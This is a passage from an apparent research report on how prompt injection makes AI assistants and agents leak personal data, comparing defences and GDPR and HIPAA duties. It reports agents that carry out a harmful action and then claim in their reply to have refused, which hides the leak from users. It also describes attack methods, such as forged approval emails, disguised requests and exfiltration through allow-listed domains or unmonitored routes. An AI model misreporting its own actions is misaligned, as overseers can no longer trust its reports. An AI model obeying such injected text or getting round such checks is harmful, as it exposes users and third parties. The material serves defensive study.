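There appears to be no published injection experiment on children's data. The nearest work, *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), studies how children understand AI toys. It includes a scenario with no attacker, in which a child tells a toy a secret and the toy later mentions it in front of the family. Children's data could still leak through injection, because an attack that can reach a parent's mailbox can also reach any school reports or details of a child's medical appointments in it.

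### Data about people who never used the assistant

Employees, patients, customers and people who have emailed someone with an AI-connected mailbox may not know that an assistant can read their records or messages. They cannot turn off the assistant's memory, choose a safer product or see the warnings shown to the user.

Attack success rates do not measure how many people a leak affects. Two assistants could each leak data in 1% of attacks, even if one disclosed only its user's birthday and the other disclosed a mailbox with messages from 300 people.

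### Harmless items that identify someone together

Suppose an attacker obtains the postal district and date of birth of an assistant's user, along with a calendar entry for the same address every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday morning. None of these details includes a name or an illness. The conversation also shows that the user is a woman.

The district has 10,000 residents, half of them women. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 29,200 possible dates of birth. The expected number of other women in the district with the same date is:

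4,999 ÷ 29,200 ≈ 0.17

The chance that no other woman in the area shares her birthday is about 84%, so anyone with a list of residents and their birthdays can probably name her. The attacker then looks up the address in the calendar and finds a dialysis clinic. From the three details together, the attacker can infer that she probably has kidney failure.

The numbers are invented, but the kinds of data are realistic, since ChatGPT leaked both the postal code and the birthday in the table. A test that scored each item separately would probably record three minor leaks, and a filter that looked for diagnoses or card numbers would block nothing.

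Ordinary conversations with assistants contain many private details. Richter (2026), in *New UB research addresses privacy leaks in digital conversations*, describes a study of nearly 250,000 real queries, where researchers marked more than 150,000 phrases that revealed something private. Seemingly harmless questions can disclose a person's travel, opinions and circumstances. The study shows what an attacker could find in a conversation history, though it did not involve prompt injection.

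### Login codes

A login code reveals nothing about its owner, but an attacker who already has the password can use it to open an account containing years of messages.

In a test case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a user asked an agent to check the inbox and deal with any pending requests. A forged email made it look as if the user had already approved forwarding login codes, and the agent sent the attacker a valid Google code. In another case, an agent forwarded an access key for a company's data platform. The harm from either leak depends on what the credential opens and whether it still works, neither of which is apparent from the credential alone.

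### How far a model's reluctance protects data

Models refuse to disclose some items. In the banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, most models withheld the password when the attacker asked only for that. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, no model exposed customer data or unneeded patient identifiers when a user openly stated a harmful aim.

This protection depends heavily on how a request is presented. When users disguised their requests for patient identifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of cases. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in three models given privacy instructions. The models opened unneeded identifiers in 0.3–1.3% of trials after a direct request, but in 43–76% when the user claimed, without evidence, that the work had been approved.

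Whether data leaks can also depend on where the attack tries to send it. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the social security numbers. When the attack instead told it to copy them into a table open to all staff, it did so about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 450–500 with the larger ones. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model less likely to send data to suspicious email addresses. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests used different combinations of agents, though the data at risk was the same.

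The kinds of data that models resist leaking do not follow legal categories. European law gives special protection to health data but not to passwords, yet models often strongly resist revealing passwords. Atlas leaked pharmacy data exactly as often as banking data, although 15 runs of each are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Models can also refuse less harmful requests more reliably than more harmful ones. In the simulated hospital, every model refused plain requests for unneeded patient identifiers, but the agents complied 47% of the time on average when given a plain instruction to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to.

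*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply. A user reading the conversation would see only the refusal, even if the agent had already leaked the data.

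## Which protections reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

A leak must pass through four stages (entry, acceptance, gathering and exit), so a protection at any one of them can stop it. Detectors target entry and training targets acceptance. Both inconvenience users little, but they work only if a model detects the attack. Limits on tools and connections, user confirmation, and information-flow control target gathering and exit. They can prevent a leak even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, but they remove features that people want.

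### Entry: screening what the assistant reads

Detectors, like the one tested on the banking agent, scan each tool result before the assistant acts on it. Anthropic calls its detectors probes. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results with and without probes in 40 coding scenarios, against the automated attacker Shade. The figures below are for models with reasoning on and count any harmful action, including data theft.

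| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes removed about 70% of the successful attacks on three of the models and hardly any on Mythos 5. They also helped less when the agent operated a screen, lowering the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

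Rahman and Kim tested a detector on data leakage specifically. It flagged all 80 pages designed to extract a secret and raised no false alarms on clean pages. But they had specified exactly which behaviours it should detect, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

A well-disguised attack is much harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack, written as a routine office email about a restructuring, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, detectors usually miss such attacks because recognizing them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

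The main drawback of detectors is false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If an assistant reads 1,000 messages a day, two of them hostile, the detector will raise about ten false alarms and two correct ones. About five out of six warnings would be false, so a user who saw them all would soon stop reading them.

Detectors can also check an add-on before anyone installs it. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Running on Claude Sonnet 5, the scanner found all 345 injections planted in test packages. The paper cites another benchmark in which fixed-rule scanners found only 21–35% of such attacks. A scan before installation cannot cover material that the skill downloads later.

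### Acceptance: training the model to rank instructions

StruQ, an early training-based defence, puts the operator's instructions and outside text in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the operator's instructions. SecAlign, a successor, uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer a reply that ignores an injected instruction over one that follows it.

Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. The ordinary model followed a crude injection in 20 of 20 attempts, and the SecAlign version followed it in none. But when the attack presented a secret as a routine part of the task, the SecAlign agent leaked it in 32.5% of attempts, compared with 21.2% for an agent with no defence. That difference is small enough to be chance, so SecAlign probably did not increase leakage, but it did not reduce it either. Its designers trained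 it for text tasks, not for agents that call tools.

Newer training uses far more attacks. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained one model to attack others while training those others to resist it and still finish their tasks. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One direct form of forged reasoning, the technique that worked so well for Ye and colleagues, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals. Training therefore seems to have almost no drawbacks for the user, which is its main advantage over every other protection.

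Indirect injection remains harder to prevent than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and on an average of 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests. The tests differ, so the ratio between the two rates means little, but the indirect rate is the relevant one for someone whose assistant reads email.

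An operator who cannot retrain a model can at least change its standing instructions. In Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of disguised attacks when the instructions said only to keep it confidential. A longer rule, which listed ways of leaking the secret and forbade sending it "in any form", reduced that to zero. But this protection is hard to rely on, because removing those three words while keeping the list raised the rate to 48.8%.

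### Gathering: keeping the data and the attacker's text apart

Dividing the assistant into two models can keep sensitive data out of reach even when an attack succeeds at the first two stages. A planner sees the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads outside text. A reader processes the outside text and returns a summary, but cannot call tools and never has access to the sensitive data.

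Rahman and Kim built a simple version on the same Llama model. None of the 80 disguised attacks extracted the secret, and the agent summarised clean pages correctly in 9 of 10 runs. The task suited the design because the planner could choose every step without knowing what the page contained. The planner can't do that for a request such as "do what this email asks", and the design reduces utility much more on such tasks.

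David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre recommends that when a model processes text from some party, the software should reduce the model's privileges to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. The rule needs no second model, but an inbox assistant that followed it strictly could not look up a calendar entry while answering an outsider's request for a meeting.

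The simplest measure at this stage is to give the assistant less data, which is a decision about governance as much as engineering.

### Exit: limiting where data can go

An allow-list lets the assistant contact only approved destinations. It stopped every attack in Rahman and Kim's tests because the software never examines the message, so no wording can influence the decision. However, it also blocks every legitimate message to an address outside the list. Data can still leak through an approved destination. VentureBeat reports that researchers extracted private data from Anthropic's Cowork through a domain on its approved list.

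A filter that searches outgoing text for the secret is less restrictive but easier to evade. Rahman and Kim improved their filter until it caught every disguised form of the secret they had prepared for, but it then missed a third of the attempts in a set that used other forms.

ChatGPT automatically loads a link only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Otherwise, ChatGPT must find another page or show the user a warning. An address made up to carry someone's birthday would not normally be in the index. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites is not enough because a reputable site may redirect the request elsewhere, and frequent warnings teach people to click through them. The index check protects against leaks through the address itself, but not against a hostile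 page that misleads the assistant or an email that carries the data.

For people who handle especially sensitive data, OpenAI introduced an optional setting called Lockdown Mode in February 2026. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what users give up:

- live web browsing, which falls back to stored copies of pages
- agent mode and deep research
- images from the web, and sometimes images in ordinary replies
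- downloading files for analysis
- live access to some connected apps, on personal accounts

The list gives a fair idea of what users lose when outgoing connections are seriously limited. Lockdown Mode still leaves memory and file uploads unchanged, does not affect OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and does not automatically turn off the apps that a company's administrators have enabled. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents all leaks.

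Coding agents often run in a sandbox, an environment that cannot reach the rest of the computer or the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Exit: asking the user

An assistant can also show the user what it is about to send and wait for approval. This keeps the assistant more useful than a ban does, and it worked in Wang and colleagues' tests of AI browsers. With real users, however, it depends on them reading the question and answering it correctly.

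Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, inserting a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

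The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and the commands were dangerous in general, not specifically attempts to leak data. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approvals with an automated check. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not include enough information for the user to decide.

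Asking users to confirm actions works better when the requests are rare and specific. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. When OpenAI's software detects that ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent. People can judge a request to send their date of birth to a site more easily than they can judge a line of code.

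Anthropic's replacement is a classifier, a model that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, including data theft. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

Anthropic argues that the classifier and the probes fail independently, because the classifier checks outgoing actions and the probes check incoming text. This is plausible for attacks prepared without access to either, but an attacker who can practise against them may defeat them one at a time, as Aim Labs did with Microsoft's safeguards in EchoLeak.

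### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and ordinary program code uses these labels to control where the data may go. *SPA* (2026), one such design, describes confidentiality labels, which record who may see a piece of data, and integrity labels, which record how far the system can trust it.

The best-known system is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). It combines labels with the division between planner and reader. The planner writes a short program for the user's task before the system reads any outside text. As the program runs, the software records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes strong reported results on AgentDojo for both CaMeL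 and a similar system, FIDES. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another system, RTBAS, which focuses on data theft and monitors what flows out of the agent.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and look up a bank balance. The user asks it to summarise new messages and report the balance.

1. The mail tool returns a message from a stranger. The software labels everything in it *untrusted*, including any address it contains.
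2. The bank tool returns a balance of £2,340, which the software labels *private*.
3. The stranger's message tells the assistant to send the balance to an outside address, and the model accepts the instruction.
4. The model calls the mail tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the balance in the text.
5. Before the tool runs, the software checks the labels against a rule:

refuse if content = private and recipient = untrusted

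Both conditions hold, so the email is never sent. The attack got through the first three stages, but the rule prevents any data from leaving by this route, however persuasive the message was.

Anything made from labelled data also inherits its labels. A text is private if any part of it came from private data, and untrusted if any part came from an untrusted source. If the model rewrites the £2,340 balance as "a little over two thousand pounds", the sentence is still labelled private, although a filter that searched for "2,340" would miss it.

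| | Address typed by the user | Address from the stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | Allowed | Refused |
| Public opening hours | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose a mortgage broker emails the user to ask for the same balance, and the user tells the assistant to send it. The software refuses because the broker's address came from an email and is therefore untrusted. The labels don't record what the user wants, so they are the same here as in the attack, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

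The user could make the broker's address trusted by approving it, but this brings back the weaknesses of user confirmation. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that, to stay usable, such systems often make exceptions to their own guarantee, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

Some systems block even more because they label less precisely, giving the model's whole context a single label. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, even an address the user typed, so it can't send private data to anyone for the rest of the session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by opening a temporary branch of the conversation to read the untrusted text. The branch can return only an answer in a fixed form, and the software then discards the branch, so the main conversation keeps its original label. No attack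 succeeded in 1,320 test episodes with this protection, but utility still varied widely by task, from 64.2% to 91%.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which works outside the model's context to check every attempt to write or share data. The researchers tested it against outsiders who talk to a personal agent and try to draw out its owner's secrets. It reduced the share of sensitive items leaked to between 0% and 3.3%, with a utility of 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The attackers used misleading requests, and the study excluded prompt injection, so the result is only indirect evidence about protection against it. FlowSeal still uses a language model for one judgement, whether a proposed message reveals a protected record in different words.

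No version protects against everything. A hostile email can still make a summary false, and labels cannot stop leaks through a route the software does not monitor, such as the one Cato found through Copilot's code interpreter.

### Why a score of zero can mislead

Testing a filter against past attacks can understate a victim's risk, which depends on the best attack that someone can find. Suppose a filter recognises 99 of the 100 ways to phrase an attack. If a test includes only those 99, the measured attack success rate will be zero, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find the hundredth and can then use it every time.

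Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. Shim and colleagues examined a defence made of detailed written rules about consent. It leaked 1.9–3.0% of sensitive items under the attacks its designers had used to develop it, but 43.8–75.6% under three new attacks. In OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The longer-trained attacker in Anthropic's coding tests had a similar effect on Opus 5.

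Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger, since few real attackers can practise on their target in this way.

If a fixed rule keeps leakage at zero, rewording the attack cannot change that result. The result holds only as long as the rule's assumptions do, so attackers will look for a redirect, an unmonitored route or a user who approves requests too readily. Engineers can find and fix these flaws one by one, which is harder to do for all the ways an attack can be worded.

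### Training or design?

Some developers and researchers think training and layered filters can make the risk acceptable. Their best evidence is how quickly attack success rates have fallen. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test coding agents, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automated checks, and 0.09% succeeded on average without them. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own checks and 19.03% without. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so the results measure resistance to attacks prepared for a different model.

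In another test, which Willison describes, people made about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. On this view, strict limits would remove most of an agent's usefulness to prevent something that now seldom happens. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker, who will sometimes be deceived. Companies employ such workers anyway, but cap the refunds they can give.

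Others hold that only limits built into a system's design give real assurance. David C argues that training can never guarantee that a model will keep data and instructions apart. Shim and colleagues add that if the model decides whether to disclose something, an attacker who can influence the conversation can influence the decision. In this view, rates from past tests give little assurance because they cover only attacks that people have already thought of. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using a system that relies on it where an injection could do irreversible damage.

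In practice the two sides overlap. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to model training and filters, and cite OpenAI's progress as a reason. The companies that train their models hardest also restrict what those models can do:

- OpenAI said in March 2026 that filtering inputs is not enough, and that developers should limit the effects of an attack that succeeds.
- Anthropic relies on training, probes and classifiers. In November 2025 Anthropic described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, and in August 2026 Anthropic called prompt injection "a moving target". It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
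- Microsoft combines marking of untrusted text and a detector, Prompt Shields, with FIDES, its own information-flow design, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports.
- Google's researchers helped to create CaMeL, though research on a design does not commit the company to using it in its products.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, in David C's December 2025 article, puts fixed limits on a system's actions ahead of attempts to keep hostile text out. It advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

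The remaining disagreement is mostly about which failures are acceptable. A low failure rate may be good enough for booking meeting rooms, because someone can change a wrong booking. But nobody can recall a diagnosis or a bank statement once a stranger has it. The case for fixed limits is therefore stronger for such data, even if they also stop the assistant from sharing it with a mortgage broker who needs it.

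## What does the evidence imply for data governance?

The EU's GDPR regulates what happens after an organisation discloses personal data to a stranger, although it does not mention prompt injection. It also sets duties that apply before any leak, such as limiting how much data a system can access.

### When a flaw becomes a data breach

*Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a legal guide, summarises Article 4(12) of the GDPR, which defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A security flaw is therefore not a personal data breach until someone's data is affected. Aim Labs did not cause a breach when it demonstrated EchoLeak by taking data from accounts it controlled, but a criminal who used the same flaw against even one employee would have.

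Incident databases sometimes blur the distinction between a vulnerability and a breach. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, an AI-generated database entry, treats the flaw as exploited and concludes that the harm was real, although neither Microsoft nor CISA had evidence of such an attack. Counting such entries as breaches would overstate how many people have lost data.

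In other ways, the legal definition of a breach is broader than data theft. It includes alteration, so an injection that corrupts what an assistant has stored about a person could be a breach even if no data leaves the system. It also includes disclosure within an organisation. In *MAFIA*, a clinician who asked about one patient received another patient's prescriptions, which would probably be a breach in a real hospital.

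A company can also violate the GDPR without suffering a breach. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, so leaving a serious known flaw open may itself be unlawful.

### Who is responsible for a leak

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer customer service emails. A software company supplies the assistant, and a third company runs the model. The assistant can read the shared mailbox and search the records of all 40,000 customers. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with the names, addresses and phone numbers of 300 customers.

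This kind of leak is realistic. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes phishing tests by Itay Yashar of Varonis in which an OpenClaw agent leaked mock access keys and customer records.

The shop is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The software company is its processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf, and the company running the model is a sub-processor. These roles depend on what each company actually does. If the software company used the emails for its own purposes, such as developing another product, it would become a controller for that use.

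The main duties that apply before a leak are as follows.

| GDPR article | Duty | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use and keep only the personal data the purpose requires, keep it secure, and be able to demonstrate compliance | Answering one customer rarely requires access to 40,000 records |
| 25 | Build data protection into the system and its default settings | The shop should not accept a default that connects the assistant to everything |
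| 28 | Choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and bind them by contract | The contract must cover security, sub-processors, help after a breach, deletion and audits |
| 32 | Provide security appropriate to the risk, and test it regularly | The shop needs evidence of how the assistant handles hostile email |
| 35 | Assess the impact beforehand if the processing is likely to create a high risk | The duty is arguable for a furniture shop, but much clearer for a hospital that connects an assistant to patient records |

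The leak would not prove that the shop broke the law. In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unauthorised disclosure does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The court also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can be grounds for compensation.

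David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixable could help the shop, because it supports the argument that no company can guarantee an assistant will ignore every hostile email. But it also means the shop could have foreseen the attack, so it would need a good explanation for giving the assistant access to every customer's record.

### When the 72 hours begin

Article 33 of the GDPR (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*) requires a controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible. The duty does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

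The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Reading a news report about a flaw in the assistant would not normally start the 72-hour notification period, but it would give the shop a reason to investigate promptly, because the GDPR also expects controllers to be able to find out whether a breach has occurred.

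Suppose the assistant sends the customer details on Monday, and an employee finds the outgoing email at 10:20 on Wednesday. The shop is now aware of the breach. According to *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the 72-hour period starts at the next full hour and continues through weekends and holidays, so it runs from 11:00 on Wednesday to 11:00 on Saturday. If the software company discovers the leak first, the EDPB regards the shop as aware once the company informs it.

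The shop would probably have to notify the regulator, since a stranger could use the details to impersonate the shop and defraud its customers. Article 34 also requires the shop to tell the customers if the risk to them is high, which is more likely if the email contained bank details, passwords or health information.

A controller does not have to tell people about a breach if encryption made the data unintelligible to whoever obtained it. This exception would rarely help after an injection, because the assistant reads and sends the data in plain form. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. The provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification* also let the regulator order the controller to inform people.

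### When the logs cannot show what left

The shop may know that the assistant answered a hostile email but have no record of what it sent. It still has to decide whether to notify. Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* sets out Article 33(3), which requires the categories and approximate number of people affected only "where possible". The shop can send an incomplete notification and add to it later. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* notes that the EDPB does not expect controllers to wait for a full risk assessment.

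Poor logging could lead the shop to report a much larger incident than the one that occurred. If a log shows that the assistant retrieved 300 customer records, the shop can report that 300 people were affected and contact them. Without the log, it may be unable to rule out the loss of all 40,000 records, and may have to alarm thousands of people whose data never leaked.

The shop must also document every breach, including any it decides not to report, as ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor* notes.

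These rules may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position also includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches require notification, but that no existing duty has changed yet. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but regulators would hear about fewer small leaks, which could be early signs that criminals are using injection successfully.

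### How US law and the EU AI Act differ

In the United States, the duties depend more on the type of data and who holds it. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most health care providers, to insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. Under HIPAA, an impermissible disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised.

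HIPAA requires the organisation to notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital that fails to check what its assistant sent may therefore not gain extra time.

All 50 states have breach laws. Most apply only to listed combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number or with bank account details and an access code. California's list also includes medical information, as well as an email address with a password that opens the account. The furniture shop's leak of names, addresses and phone numbers would not trigger most of these laws, though it would be a breach under the GDPR. The same is true of data that identifies someone only in combination, such as a postcode and a birthday.

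The EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems themselves to have appropriate cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves (Article 15). An ordinary email assistant is not usually high-risk, but one that screens job applicants may be. This duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The November 2025 package also covers the AI Act, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so organisations need to check which date applies to their system.

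### What regulators advise

Several authorities have addressed agents directly:

- In April 2025, the EDPB published an expert's report on assessing privacy risks in systems built on language models, including agents.
- In January 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office published an early assessment of agents. It emphasised that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop or deploy.
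- The same month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data access before deployment and to keep people accountable for what it does.
- Also in January 2026, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for information on securing agents and gave indirect prompt injection as one of the risks.
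- In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data.

These documents differ in legal force. CAISI's request for evidence imposed no duties, and the Singapore framework is voluntary. The Dutch warning applied existing law to a type of product people were already using.

Some governments restrict what their staff may enter into AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Taiwan's October 2023 guidelines bar government staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. The guidelines allow more use of closed models on government premises, depending on how the data is classified. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells officials not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms.

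Such rules reduce how much data an assistant holds, but they depend on staff deciding what to type. They do little to protect personal data that is already in a mailbox the assistant can search by itself.

### PrivacyBench: leaks without injected text

An assistant could still reveal secrets even if an organisation solved prompt injection. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that search a user's personal documents and reply to other people in the user's name. The researchers created four fictional communities with 48 users and nearly 32,000 documents, including private messages, purchase histories and chats with AI assistants. For each secret, they listed the people allowed to know it.

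A second language model then played someone talking to the assistant. For up to ten rounds, it either asked about a secret directly or steered the conversation towards related subjects. For example, it might try to learn about a surprise party by talking about 1980s music. The test did not include hostile instructions hidden in a document. A conversation counted as a leak only if the assistant fully revealed a secret to someone who was not supposed to know it.

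The table gives the researchers' averages for five models from 2025, with ordinary instructions and with added instructions to protect secrets.

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant leaked a secret | 15.80% | 5.12% |
| Turns in which it retrieved a secret document it should not have used | 62.80% | 62.34% |
| Conversations in which it withheld a secret from someone allowed to know it | 35.75% | 27.80% |

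Averaging the published results with equal weight for each model gives slightly higher leakage rates, 16.2% and 6.1%, but the same overall pattern. The instructions made the models less likely to leak data but did not change what the search system gave them.

Privacy instructions were also unreliable. With them, Llama 4 Maverick's leakage under direct questioning fell from 18.72% to 0.46%, but Kimi K2's rose from 14.58% to 18.13%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue for checking who is allowed to know something before the search system retrieves it. An injection filter would not help, because ordinary conversation caused these leaks.

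The documents were synthetic and the models are no longer current, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often a real assistant would leak data. The strict definition of a leak also excludes hints and partial disclosures, which could let a colleague guess a secret.

### HD Moore's test: leaks through suppliers

A company behind an assistant can also lose the data in a prompt, even if the assistant handles that prompt perfectly. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) gives his own account of the Dragos test with planted secrets, which uncovered breaches at three providers. The secrets included keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, and each prompt also contained a unique web link.

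*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) dates the earliest of the three breaches to mid-July 2026. In the largest breach, attackers took everything Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 keys. They tried some of the keys within hours.

The affected providers were also processing real customers' requests, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those requests too. This is stronger evidence of harm to real users than the flaws demonstrated in Copilot, although the attackers broke in rather than using prompt injection. The count of three is a minimum, because the method detects a theft only when someone uses the bait.

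Some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, which is meant to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts and replies afterward. The provider still has to process a prompt to answer it, so an intruder who already has access to the provider's systems can copy the prompt as it arrives.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that, on one marketplace, requests went to the reseller with the lowest price, and resellers could turn on logging to read and keep them. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked for no data collection or no retention.

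OpenRouter passes requests to many model providers. In November, its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 access points, some as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and linked to notices from providers, including one from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July 2026.

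This makes it difficult for a controller to satisfy Article 28. The shop has to authorise its processors' use of sub-processors, but it can be hard to know who those sub-processors are when a service picks the cheapest seller for each request. A reseller that reads prompts for its own purposes is not following the shop's instructions. And a processor cannot report a breach it has not noticed, and all three providers were unaware of theirs until Dragos contacted them.

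### Give each task only the data it needs

The number of people at risk depends on how much data the assistant can reach as well as on how often attacks succeed. In the worst case, where each successful attack takes everything in reach:

expected records lost = hostile emails × attack success rate × records in reach

Suppose the furniture shop receives 100 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If each successful attack leaks all 40,000 records the assistant can open, the expected loss is 20,000 records a year. A model that halves the success rate reduces this to 10,000. If the assistant can instead open only the record of the customer it is helping, the expected loss falls to 0.5 records a year.

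Kearns found a similar benefit after redesigning a medical application to give each agent only the data its task needed. The shop would also need a reliable way to decide whose record to open, such as a customer login. Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a model misidentify who sent a message, so a sender's name in an email would not be enough.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of organisations had suffered AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no breach, we cannot conclude that missing controls caused the breaches.

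Assistants should also not process strangers' emails in the same context as sensitive records. EchoLeak worked because Copilot put an outsider's message in the same context as internal documents. An organisation can exclude folders of personnel files, medical certificates and similar records from the assistant's searches, even if employees can open them themselves. These exclusions do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

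### Keep memory short and check deletion

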